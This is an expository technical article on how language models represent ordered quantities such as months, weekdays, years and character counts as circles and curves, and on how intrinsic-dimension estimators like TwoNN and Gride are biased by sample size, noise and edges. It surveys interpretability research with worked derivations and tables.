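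*The Geometry of Thought* (2026) describes "universal oscillatory dynamics" in reasoning paths, with a coherence of about −0.4 regardless of subject or model size. If coherence means the cosine between successive displacements, unrelated points would have a coherence of −0.5, because an unusually far move in one direction tends to be followed by a move back. A free random walk would have a coherence of 0. If the similarity of two points is multiplied by a factor r with each step of separation, the cosine is −(1 − r)/2, so a value of −0.4 implies an r of 0.2. On this reading, the reported paths are much closer to unrelated points than to an oscillation or a random walk.

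## Circles and curves for months, years and numbers

Months, years and numbers have a natural order, so their activations can form circles and curves even when each comes from a separate prompt. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found the best-known examples in two older open language models, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). They used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a large set of directions and describe each activation with only a few of them. They grouped similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and ran PCA on the results. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. The circles usually appeared in components 2 and 3, because component 1 tracked how strongly the group responded.

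Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found a curve for the number of characters since the last line break, a quantity that the text never states. They wrapped prose at fixed widths of up to 150 characters, gave it to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, and averaged the early-layer activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components explained 95% of the variance of these averages, and the first three traced a helix-like curve. The similarity between two counts' vectors was positive for nearby counts, negative for counts further apart, and positive again for counts further apart still. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern "ringing".

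A random walk of 150 steps has 91% of its variance in its first six principal components, so the six components here are not remarkable in themselves. A linear probe, which predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates, recovered the character count well (R² = 0.985). But Gurnee and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the counts lie along a line. Counts along a half cosine, which is nearly a straight line, would also give a high R².

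### From word counts to waves

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, traced these shapes to how often words occur near each other. Their theory starts with word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j occur close together, and let Pᵢ and Pⱼ be their overall frequencies. The theory uses the table

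Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

An entry in the table is zero if the two words are unrelated and positive if they occur together more often than expected by chance. Earlier work had shown that algorithms such as word2vec learn vectors whose inner products approximate this table. The part of the table for the twelve months is therefore approximately the Gram matrix of their embeddings.

Suppose that how often two months occur together, relative to their frequencies, depends only on how far apart they are in the year. Then January and February, November and December, and December and January all have the same entry. This is the same structure as the ring of smoothed points, so the constant-diagonal argument applies. The principal components are therefore sines and cosines, and the circle in the embeddings comes from the word counts.

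To predict how much variance each wave has, Karkada and colleagues assumed that similarity falls exponentially with separation, as exp(−x/σ). They let the year run from −1 to 1, so σ = 1 corresponds to six months. They also added up separations over repeated laps of the year, because a mention of April and January may refer to the January before or the January after. With many closely spaced dates, the sum in the constant-diagonal argument becomes an integral:

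aₙ² = 2∫₀^∞ exp(−x/σ) cos(πnx) dx = 2σ/(1 + σ²π²n²).

Here aₙ² is proportional to the variance of each of the two components with n cycles a year. When σ is large, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and aₙ² is close to 2/(σπ²n²), which is the 1/n² law of the random walk. The table gives the combined share of each sine and cosine pair for a ring of many dates.

| Separation over which similarity falls by a factor of e | One cycle a year | Two cycles | Three cycles |
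|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month (σ = 1/6) | 31% | 19% | 12% |
| 2 months (σ = 1/3) | 47% | 18% | 9% |
| 6 months (σ = 1) | 59% | 16% | 7% |
| Much longer than a year | 61% | 15% | 7% |

The last row has the same shares as the first three components of an ordinary random walk, except that two components split each share. The top two components form the circle. Adding a component with two cycles a year bends the circle up and down twice, into the saddle shape that researchers call a "Pringle". Similarly, the character-count curve has ripples because faster waves add smaller bends to the slow ones.

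Years have a beginning and an end, so their similarity table doesn't wrap around. The variance formula becomes 2σ/(1 + σ²k²), where the frequencies k depend on σ and are no longer whole multiples of π. For the slowest wave, k = π − arctan(σk). If similarity falls by a factor of e over the whole span of years, the first two waves turn through 3.67 and 6.39 radians, the same angles as for Diaconis and colleagues' legislators.

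### Tests on Wikipedia and language models

Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The table for months had nearly constant diagonals, and an exponential curve fitted them well except on the main diagonal, where each month is paired with itself. A constant error there only shifts every eigenvalue equally. They estimated σ from the word counts and used it to predict the shape of the embeddings.

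The predictions matched both the Wikipedia embeddings and the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. For the years 1700 to 2020, plots of one component against another followed the predicted Lissajous curves. The theory correctly predicted the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves, but not their absolute size.

Departures from these shapes reveal more about the particular text and model than the overall curve does, because a smooth decline in similarity can't explain them. The curves for years have kinks at the two world wars because so many Wikipedia articles discuss those years that they don't fit the general pattern. In the word embeddings, "May" lies away from the circle of months because "may" is also a verb, so the researchers left it out when calculating the components. In Gemma, a prompt that made clear the word was a month brought it back towards the circle.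 Gemma also splits numbers into single digits, which made its activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 more alike than the theory predicts.

In another test, Karkada and colleagues set the table entry for every pair of months to zero, the value for unrelated words. They describe this as removing every sentence in which two months co-occur, though they edited the table rather than the text. In embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, the months still appeared in the right order around a circle, again with May left out of the PCA.

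This happens because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite, so these words can determine the months' positions. The circle returned when the researchers kept only the months and ten highly seasonal words, but not when they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen". The erased entries matter little because, if N words follow the seasons, the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to N, while the erased block still has only 144 entries. Its effect on the leading waves shrinks as N grows. The circle of months thus reflects a real and widespread pattern in English text.

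The same theory weakens a popular argument that language models contain maps and timelines, which relies on linear probes that predict a year or a city's latitude from activations. Such a probe should succeed whenever similarity falls smoothly with distance, because a few slow waves can together closely approximate a straight line. Karkada and colleagues proved that the probe's error shrinks steadily as it uses more components. They also mapped the components for the 48 contiguous US states and found slow gradients and waves, much like those in Novembre and Stephens's simulated genetic maps. In Gemma they had to skip component 1, which distinguished states whose names take two tokens, such as West Virginia.

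### Chords and stars

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extended the argument to other symmetries. A symmetry here is a set of moves that leave the co-occurrence table unchanged, such as shifting every month forward by one. Applying a move to an eigenvector gives another eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. For example, shifting a cosine by a month gives a mixture of the cosine and the sine of the same frequency, so the two share an eigenvalue. For other symmetries, irreducible representations replace the sines and cosines. These are the smallest sets of patterns that the moves mix only among themselves, and each symmetry has its own.

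Storan and colleagues used a Wikipedia sample of 17 million words for the months. The average cosine between predicted and actual positions was 0.96, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the month labels.

They then studied the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales. The moves were transposition, which raises every chord by the same interval, and inversion, which swaps major and minor. If the symmetry were exact, 19 numbers would determine the 300 separate entries of the co-occurrence table. The best such table explained 82% of the variation in the real one, and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close. In the leading plane, the chords formed the circle of fifths, a standard diagram in music theory, and their predicted and actual positions had an average cosine of 0.98. The circle also appeared in ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences. The average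 cosine there was 0.91, but that prediction used the model's own similarities.

Their last example is the night sky, where Berdnikov and Liokumovich had reported that language models represent stars and constellations on a sphere. If similarity depends only on the angle between two objects, the principal components should be spherical harmonics, which are the waves that fit on a sphere. The three that vary most slowly are the three coordinates of a point, so plotting them gives a sphere. The next five add finer patterns.

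Storan and colleagues found the harmonics in the predicted order in five of seven models. In Mistral Large 2, they searched the first four components for the globe and compared it with the true positions of 188 objects. The average cosine was 0.92, but only 0.12 when they shuffled the objects and repeated the search. However, angular separation explained only about half of the variation in similarity between the objects' activations (R² = 0.49), so the symmetry is far from exact.

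To look for a source of the pattern in text, they tested 24 astronomy books and kept the four in which words for objects close together in the sky tended to occur together. At their 5% significance threshold, about one book would have passed by chance. Word counts from the four books gave a rougher globe, with a cosine of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects.

### What the correct order rules out

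The order of the points is strong evidence against pure noise. There are 6!/2 = 360 ways to arrange seven days around a circle, ignoring the starting point and direction. If the days' activations were unrelated, PCA would place them in calendar order about once in 360 attempts. For twelve months, the chance is about one in 20 million.

The weekday figure is weaker evidence because Engels and colleagues scored up to four planes for each group of directions and displayed those with the clearest circles. The chance of finding the correct order in at least one of four independent planes is about 1 in 90. But the days also formed circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and no realistic number of attempts would explain the correct order of the months.

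The correct order shows that neighbouring days or months have similar activations, including Sunday and Monday, and December and January. It does not show that a model calculates with the circle, because any similarity that varies smoothly around a ring gives the same shape. GPT-2 is a clear example. Engels and colleagues asked three models questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" and counted an answer as correct if the right day or month scored highest among the valid options.

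| | Days correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Expected from guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has both circles, yet it does no better than guessing.

### Moving a day around the circle

To test whether the other two models use their circles, Engels and colleagues changed the activations. At the token for the day, they took the top five principal components and fitted a plane in which the seven days lay as close as possible to evenly spaced points on a circle. They then moved the activation to another day's point and set everything outside the plane to its average. They did this 294 times for days and 1,584 times for months, and measured how far the model's scores shifted from the original answer to the answer for the new day or month.

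In early layers, changing these two coordinates had almost as much effect as copying the whole activation from a prompt with a different day. It usually had more effect than copying all five components, but that comparison is uneven because copying the five components left the rest of the activation in place, where it could still identify the original day.

The result also held without fitting a plane to the task. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the weekday plane that the sparse autoencoder had found worked nearly as well as the fitted plane, putting the new answer ahead by 2.01 points on average, compared with 2.58. The autoencoder's plane also transferred better between layers. At layer 6, it put the new answer ahead by 2.32 points, while the plane fitted at layer 8 had almost no effect.

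These experiments show that later layers use the plane to identify the day, but not that the model adds two days by rotating the circle. The same test would succeed with any arrangement that kept the seven days apart. Engels and colleagues also moved the activation to points across the plane, both inside and outside the circle, and found that the answer depended mainly on the angle. That would also happen if later layers responded to the nearest day.

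Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B does the calculation. They found that for "six months after August", the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. The addition happens at the last token of the question, at layer 18 of 32. They identified a small subspace for the result there and copied its contents between prompts. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer February about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Copying from the month question into an ordinary sum produced 14, or sometimes 114, and this kind of copying had similar results in over 60% of cases.

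A calendar circle of twelve months could not support this result, because sums of 9 and 21 both mean September and would occupy the same point. The model represented them differently. Even when it gave the wrong month, as for "twenty months after October", the copied result was the correct sum in 63% of cases. Feucht and colleagues also used Engels and colleagues' method to look for the calendar circle at the last token, but could not find it reliably until layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

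The addition uses circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and other numbers suited to decimal arithmetic. Smooth similarity favours the slowest waves, so it wouldn't explain periods as short as 2 and 5. The researchers traced most of layer 18's contribution to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer. Switching these off cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the layer's other neurons reduced it only to 86%.

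The two sets of experiments are compatible, because the circle could identify the month and later layers could convert it to a number. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions about adding time, so other models may calculate differently.

### Can a generic shape still be useful?

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on *Arithmetic in the Wild*, argue in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* that the shape matters even if it comes from the statistics of text. They asked Llama 3.1 8B similar questions about days and months, averaged its layer-28 activations for each correct answer and drew a smooth closed curve through the averages. They drew a second curve through the model's average output probabilities. Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99 for days and 0.89 for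 months.

They then moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. The outputs stayed closer to the model's normal outputs along the curve, with a total departure of 0.34 for days and 0.36 for months, compared with 0.93 and 1.09 along the straight line. They also worked backwards, searching for activations that would move the outputs smoothly from one day to the next. The resulting paths resembled the activation curve (R² = 0.77) more than a straight line did (0.42).

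Part of the curve's advantage comes from how it is constructed. A curved path from Monday to Thursday passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, so the model outputs those days along the way, while a straight path misses those averages. The experiment shows that the curve is a good path between answers, but not that the points between one day's average and the next represent anything in the model.

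Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the points between days in the same model. When they moved the activation around the circle at layer 2, the output barely changed near each day and then changed quickly between days. The smooth changes that Wurgaft and colleagues found appeared only when they moved the activation at a layer close to the output. Small changes to the activation also had the least effect near the seven days, both inside and outside the circle, which gives the spokes in the title. The pattern was partly due to the scores for the weekday names, but a weaker version remained without them.

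Engels and colleagues had suggested that the circle might represent time continuously, because "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts, but clock times shifted a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time for an event by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

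Gupta and colleagues also examined about 33,000 excerpts of web text ending in a weekday. The activations for each day were widely scattered, but most of the scatter came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days together. After they removed this shared shift, the activations formed seven separate clusters. They stress that the circle is not spurious, but say the gaps between days don't seem to represent intermediate times. Days are separate categories, so the result may not hold for quantities that vary continuously.

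Character counts have many more values, and here Gurnee and colleagues have better evidence that a model uses the curve. They removed the leading components of the count from one early layer and compared the effect with removing the same number of random directions. The model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. In another experiment, they took a 42-character line and replaced the six-dimensional part of the activation that encodes the count with the average for a different count, which changed whether the model predicted a line break.

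They also identified how the model uses the curve. To decide whether a line is nearly full, the model must compare the current count with the usual line width, which has a similar curve. Certain attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width and the match is strongest just before the end of the line. Several heads do this with different offsets, and together they give a precise estimate of the space remaining. A randomly chosen head in the same layer did not line up the curves.

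Generic sine and cosine waves are well suited to comparing a character count with a line width. Shifting by one character rotates each sine and cosine pair, so a single linear operation, which an attention head can perform, slides the whole curve along itself. Most other curves can't be shifted this way. If the counts lay on a straight line, multiplying count by width would give a number that kept rising, with no peak where the two matched. The character-count curve is close to a combination of such waves, since sines and cosines explained at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components.

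The mechanism also led to a successful prediction about the model's mistakes. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that some of the counting heads, which normally attend to the previous line break, attend instead to "@@" in records of code changes. When they inserted "@@" into ordinary prose, it drew the heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the model's prediction of the next one. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, and strings that diverted more attention tended to cause more disruption.

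## How nearest-neighbour estimators work, and how sample size and scale change the answer

The common estimators of intrinsic dimension use the distances between neighbouring points, and they all rely on how the number of neighbours grows with radius. If points are spread evenly along a line, doubling the radius around one point doubles the number of neighbours within it. On an evenly covered sheet, the number goes up by a factor of four, and in an evenly filled solid by a factor of eight. In d dimensions, the number of neighbours within radius r grows as r^d, so d can be estimated from how fast the number grows with r.

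### From neighbour counts to a formula

Let T₁, T₂ and so on be the distances from a point to its first neighbour, its second neighbour and so on. Suppose that the points are independent draws and that their density is even out to the k-th neighbour. The k − 1 nearer neighbours are then equally likely to lie anywhere in the ball of radius Tₖ. The chance that one of them lies within a fraction u of that radius is u^d, the smaller ball's share of the volume. This makes the natural logarithm of Tₖ/Tⱼ average 1/d over the nearer neighbours, and inverting the observed average gives an estimate of the dimension:

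d̂ = [ (1/(k − 1)) · Σ log(Tₖ/Tⱼ) ]⁻¹, summing over j = 1, …, k − 1.

Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, derived this formula by finding the value of d that makes the observed distances most probable. The formula gives a separate estimate at every point.

TwoNN, which Facco and colleagues introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2018), uses only the first two neighbours. By the same argument, the first neighbour lies closer than T₂/μ with probability (1/μ)^d, so

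P(T₂/T₁ > μ) = μ^(−d).

This is a Pareto distribution with d as its only unknown. The density has dropped out, because crowding the points together shrinks both distances in the same proportion. It therefore needs to be even only as far as the second neighbour, which is why Facco and colleagues kept the neighbourhood so small. Pooling the ratios μᵢ from all N points gives

d̂ = N / Σ log μᵢ.

The original method instead fits a straight line to the distribution of the ratios, which gives the same answer in large samples. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) includes a shorter formula, log 2/log μ, where μ is the median ratio. The median is 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.07 in ten and 1.007 in a hundred, so in high dimensions the estimate depends on very small differences between distances.

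Gride (the generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator) compares more distant neighbours. Denti and colleagues developed it in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2021). In its usual form it takes the ratio μ = T₂ₖ/Tₖ, where k is the neighbourhood scale. If the density is even out to neighbour 2k, the ratio has the probability density

f(μ) = d(μ^d − 1)^(k−1) / (B(k, k) · μ^(d(2k−1)+1)).

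The beta function B(k, k) is a constant once k is fixed. Setting k = 1 recovers TwoNN's Pareto distribution. For larger k there is no formula for the best d, so software searches for it numerically. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) shows that the likelihoods for different dimensions overlap less as k grows, so a larger k separates dimensions more sharply.

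### Four points by hand

Suppose four points in a data set have these distances to their nearest neighbours:

| Point | T₁ | T₂ | T₃ | T₄ | T₂/T₁ | log(T₂/T₁) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.182 |
| B | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.693 |
| C | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.182 |
| D | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.916 |

The logarithms add up to 1.974, so TwoNN gives 4/1.974, or 2.03.

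At point A, Levina and Bickel's formula with k = 4 uses the logarithms of 2.0/1.0, 2.0/1.2 and 2.0/1.7, which are 0.693, 0.511 and 0.163. Their mean is 0.456, and its inverse gives an estimate of 2.2. The other three points give 2.4, 3.2 and 2.2.

The next step is to combine the four local estimates. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) gives two options, the ordinary mean and the harmonic mean, which averages the inverses and then inverts the result. Here the choice makes little difference (2.49 or 2.43). It matters much more with k = 2, where the local estimates are 5.5, 1.4, 5.5 and 1.1. Their ordinary mean is 3.4, while their harmonic mean is 2.03, the same as the TwoNN estimate. The harmonic mean is the better choice because the logarithms average to 1/d.

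Gride with k = 2 uses the ratio T₄/T₂, which is 1.67, 1.25, 1.33 and 1.20 for the four points. Under the density above, the joint likelihood of these ratios is highest at d = 2.7.

None of these estimates is very reliable with only four points. The standard error of TwoNN is about d/√N, so its estimate here is 2 ± 1. With 10,000 points, the standard error falls to about 1% of the estimate. But this accounts only for random sampling variation, and the estimate can still be off by 50% if the density is uneven across the neighbourhood.

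### When the nearest neighbour is far away

The argument from volume treats the neighbourhood as a small patch of the data. In high dimensions no practical sample makes it small. If N points fill a ball of radius 1 evenly, about Nr^d of them lie within r of the centre. The nearest one is therefore at a distance of about N^(−1/d). For 10,000 points:

| Dimension | Distance to the nearest neighbour, as a fraction of the radius |
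|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.91 |

In a 100-dimensional ball, even the sampled point closest to the centre is nine tenths of the way to the edge. Bringing the nearest neighbour to within a tenth of the radius takes 10^d points in d dimensions, or ten billion when d = 10.

The physicists Jean-Pierre Eckmann and David Ruelle turned this kind of counting into a limit in 1992. They were writing about an older measure, the correlation dimension, which uses the number of pairs of points closer together than r. N points form about N²/2 pairs, and a fraction of roughly ρ^d of them are closer than ρ times the diameter of the data. For there to be any such pairs, d can't be much more than

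2 log N / log(1/ρ).

With ρ = 0.1, the highest measurable dimension is 6 for 1,000 points and 8 for 10,000. Measuring a dimension of 100 would require 10⁵⁰ points. These limits are halved if every point must have a neighbour within the scale set by ρ.

TwoNN and related estimators often return values far above these limits. This is possible because they never compare distances over a tenfold range. But values that high depend on the assumption that the density stays even over distances nearly as large as the data set itself, and nobody can check this from the sample.

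Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, tested TwoNN and Levina and Bickel's estimator with k = 20 on data of known dimension. For each dimension, they drew 5,000 points evenly from a ball and repeated this 20 times. Both estimates were too low, and the shortfall grew drastically with the true dimension. Other choices of k did not remove it. The shortfall stayed about the same when they placed a 50-dimensional ball in spaces with more and more coordinates.

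The shortfall comes mostly from points near the edge of the data. In 100 dimensions, half of a ball's volume lies in the outermost 0.7% of its radius, so nearly every point is close to the edge. Much of the neighbourhood around such a point lies outside the ball, where there are no data, and this empty fraction grows with the neighbourhood's radius r. The number of neighbours therefore grows more slowly than r^d.

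A rough calculation gives the size of the effect. Around a point on the edge, the part of the neighbourhood that contains data is shaped like a lens, and its widest cross-section has a radius of r√(1 − r²/4). In high dimensions, the volume of the lens grows approximately as the d-th power of this radius. Finding the r at which the lens should contain one of N points, and then the rate at which its volume is growing there, gives

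d̂ ≈ 2dt/(1 + t), where t = √(1 − N^(−2/d)).

The formula leaves out smaller factors, which makes its values run slightly high. For 5,000 points:

| True dimension | Approximate estimate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 35 |
| 100 | 57 |
| 500 | 155 |
| 1,000 | 230 |
| 4,096 | 500 |

When the true dimension is high, the estimate grows only as the square root of the true dimension. It also improves very slowly with more data. Increasing the sample from 5,000 points to a million would raise the estimate for a 100-dimensional ball from 57 to 66.

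TwoNN is nearly unaffected by sample size for data with a handful of dimensions, but not for data with a hundred, so Chun and colleagues' description of it as unaffected does not hold in general.

Schulte and Rügamer note that papers often deal with the problem by calling the estimate a lower bound, and object that comparing two lower bounds is informative only if the bias is consistent. For evenly filled balls sampled with the same number of points, the formula keeps the estimates in the right order but shrinks the gaps between them, so dimensions of 1,000 and 4,096 come out as 230 and 500. Real activations don't fill balls evenly, so two sets with the same dimension can have different estimates because one has more points near an edge, or because some of its directions are too narrow to affect the distances between neighbours. If the data are noisy, the estimate may not be a lower bound.

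### Noise at short distances

Measurement noise raises estimates, as it did for the simulated Swiss roll, because neighbours differ in their noise as well as in their positions. If the noise is larger than the spacing between points, it accounts for most of the difference between neighbours.

The amount is easy to calculate when the noise is spread thinly over many coordinates. It then adds nearly the same amount, c², to every squared distance, so a neighbour at a true distance of r appears at √(r² + c²). All the distances become more alike, their ratios move towards one, and the estimate rises to

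d̂ = d(1 + c²/r²).

If the noise is as large as the distance to the neighbour, the estimate is twice the true dimension. This can happen even when the noise in each coordinate is tiny. In a space of 4,096 coordinates, independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each puts two otherwise identical points about 0.9 apart.

More data makes this worse for TwoNN because the nearest neighbours get closer, which reduces r while c stays the same. Increasing the sample size therefore reduces the underestimation caused by having too few points, but makes the estimate more sensitive to noise.

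Using more distant neighbours increases r. The k-th neighbour is about k^(1/d) times as far away as the first, so the formula also shows how much a larger k helps. The table assumes that the noise is as large as the distance to the nearest neighbour.

| Neighbour used | Estimate when d = 2 | Estimate when d = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.0 | 20 |
| 16th | 2.1 | 15.7 |
| 128th | 2.0 | 13.8 |

In two dimensions, using 16 neighbours is enough to avoid most of the effect of noise, but in ten dimensions the estimate is still 38% too high at the 128th neighbour.

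Later simulations also show the inflation at short distances that Denti and colleagues described. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) compared Gride with MiND, an estimator that works at a shorter range, on benchmark data of known dimension. At the highest noise level, estimates from distances alone were too high by 12.0% for MiND and 8.7% for Gride. In versions that also used the angles between neighbours, MiND was more accurate on clean data, but Gride was more accurate from fairly low noise levels upward. A larger k therefore makes estimates less sensitive to noise but less accurate on clean data.

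A language model's activations contain no measurement noise, since the same input normally gives the same vector. But they do vary with details such as small differences in wording, which may count as noise, depending on the research question. This variation affects the estimate in the same way that measurement noise would.

### Curvature, gaps and edges at long distances

With larger neighbourhoods, the curvature of the data also affects the estimate. On a ring, the straight-line distance between two points is shorter than the distance along the ring, so widening the radius adds more points than it would on a straight line. When the neighbourhood extends 60 degrees in each direction, the estimated dimension is 1.10 instead of 1.

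Curvature doesn't always have this effect. On the surface of an ordinary sphere, the area within a straight-line distance r of a point is exactly πr², the same as on a flat sheet, so the estimate remains two. On higher-dimensional spheres, the number of neighbours grows more slowly with distance than in flat space, so the estimate falls.

Gaps between clusters can lower the estimate much further. Suppose the data form tight clusters of 20 points, with the clusters ten times as far apart as the points within them. Gride with k = 16 compares the distance to the 16th neighbour, which is in the same cluster, with the distance to the 32nd, which isn't, so the ratio is about 10. Since the median of T₂ₖ/Tₖ is 2^(1/d) for any k, Gride's estimate will be about log 2/log 10, or 0.3, even if each cluster is ten-dimensional.

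*Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2024) describes a trade-off in choosing neighbourhood size. TwoNN is the most likely to satisfy the assumption of even density because it uses the smallest neighbourhoods, but it is also the most sensitive to noise. The paper's method varies the neighbourhood size from point to point, making each neighbourhood as large as it can be while the density within it stays roughly even.

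### Reading a plateau

Most researchers choose a single k for the whole data set. They plot the estimate against k and look for a plateau, a range of k over which the estimate stays roughly constant. Noise dominates the estimate when k is smaller than the values on a good plateau, and curvature and uneven density dominate when k is larger.

Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, used this method for several language and speech models. They took 10,000 short text or audio samples per model, ran Gride with k from 1 to 4,096, and picked a flat part of the curve by eye. The chosen values differed widely:

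| Model | Chosen k |
|---|---|
| OPT-125m | 64 |
| OPT-13b | 32 |
| Pythia-160m | 128 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 16 |
| WavLM-large (speech) | 2 in the first eight layers, then 1 |

Cheng and colleagues chose a k of 16, 32 or 64 for earlier training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9b. Comparing dimensions between these models or checkpoints therefore also means comparing neighbourhood sizes. Their main results compare layers within a model, where k is the same except in WavLM, and they found that halving or doubling k did not change the general pattern across layers.

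A plateau in k is not necessarily a plateau in distance, however. Going from neighbour k to neighbour K multiplies the distance by about (K/k)^(1/d). The table shows how much distance a sweep covers:

| Dimension | From the 1st to the 128th neighbour | From the 1st to the 4,096th neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.3 times as far | 64 times as far |
| 10 | 1.62 times | 2.30 times |
| 20 | 1.27 times | 1.52 times |
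| 50 | 1.10 times | 1.18 times |

In two dimensions, the 128th neighbour is more than ten times as far away as the first, so an estimate that stays steady across that range is good evidence of a two-dimensional surface. In 50 dimensions, the 128th neighbour is only 10% farther away than the first. The estimate has almost no chance to vary with scale, so a steady value is little evidence that the data have 50 dimensions at other scales. Plotting the estimate against the average neighbour distance instead of k would show how narrow the range of scales is.

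Sometimes there is no plateau. In *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied Levina and Bickel's estimator to the activations of many vision models and found that the estimated dimension fell steadily as the neighbourhood grew. They interpret this as a difference between local and global structure, and plots of the activations showed more distinct clusters at the global scale.

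But edges alone produce a falling curve. Replacing N with N/k in the approximation for a ball gives the estimate at the k-th neighbour. For 5,000 points in 100 dimensions, the estimate falls from 57 at the first neighbour to 43 at the hundredth, even though the ball has no clusters and has the same structure at every scale. The fall that Yu and colleagues observed is therefore weak evidence of a change in structure unless it is steeper than the fall for a ball of similar dimension.

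Their main finding is harder to explain this way. Models with lower estimated dimension classified images more accurately and had activations more like those of other models and of the human visual cortex, and the relationship was strongest for small neighbourhoods. A bias that affected every model alike would not change their order, so it would not create such a correlation. The estimate may reflect something useful about the distances between neighbours, even if it is far from the true number of dimensions.

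### The participation ratio of a finite sample

The participation ratio involves no neighbours, but small samples distort it too. With P inputs and Q neurons, the approximation that Chun and colleagues derived is

1/(measured ratio) ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/(true ratio).

The 1/P term comes from comparing each input with itself. The sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is the denominator of the participation ratio, equals the sum of the squared entries of the Gram matrix. Suppose that every activation has length one and that the true ratio is γ. The squared inner product of two different inputs then averages 1/γ, while that of an input with itself is always 1. So the denominator consists of P from the diagonal and P(P − 1)/γ from everything else. The eigenvalues add up to P, so the measured ratio is

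P²/(P + P(P − 1)/γ) ≈ 1/(1/P + 1/γ).

With 200 inputs and a true ratio of 500, the diagonal contributes 200 and the rest of the table only about 80, so most of the denominator comes from comparing each input with itself. The same reasoning applied to neurons gives the 1/Q term.

For a true ratio of 500 and 4,096 neurons, the formula gives:

| Inputs | Measured participation ratio |
|---|---|
| 200 | 138 |
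| 1,000 | 308 |
| 10,000 | 427 |
| Unlimited | 446 |

Measuring one category of text with 200 examples and another with 1,000 can make the second appear to have more than twice the dimension of the first, even when the two are identical. With 200 inputs, the measured ratio can't exceed 191, whatever the true value.

The formula assumes a large true ratio and activations of roughly equal length. When lengths vary, a few long vectors dominate and the sample is effectively smaller. If only a tenth of the inputs have vectors of substantial length, P inputs count as P/10. Chun and colleagues also derived a more general formula that accounts for varying lengths.

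Their correction estimates the numerator and the denominator separately, and leaves out the self-comparisons by averaging only over combinations in which all the inputs are different and all the neurons are different. Centring the data mixes every input into the mean, so the full calculation needs combinations of up to four distinct inputs. Each estimate is then correct on average, whatever the distribution of the activations. Dividing one by the other introduces a small new bias, but in simulations with a true dimension of 50 it was negligible unless the sample was very small.

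For a language model, researchers can usually record all the neurons, so only the inputs are a sample. Chun and colleagues tested this case with a Llama 3 base model and 483 sentences in each of nine languages. They took the 4,096-coordinate activation at the last token of each sentence and repeatedly recalculated the dimension from random subsets of the sentences. The uncorrected ratio rose as they added sentences, and correcting only for neurons did not help. Correcting for inputs made the result nearly independent of the number of sentences, whether or not they also corrected for neurons. With a tenth of the sentences, about 48 per language, the uncorrected values were far too low at every layer, but the pattern of rises and falls across layers was roughly right.

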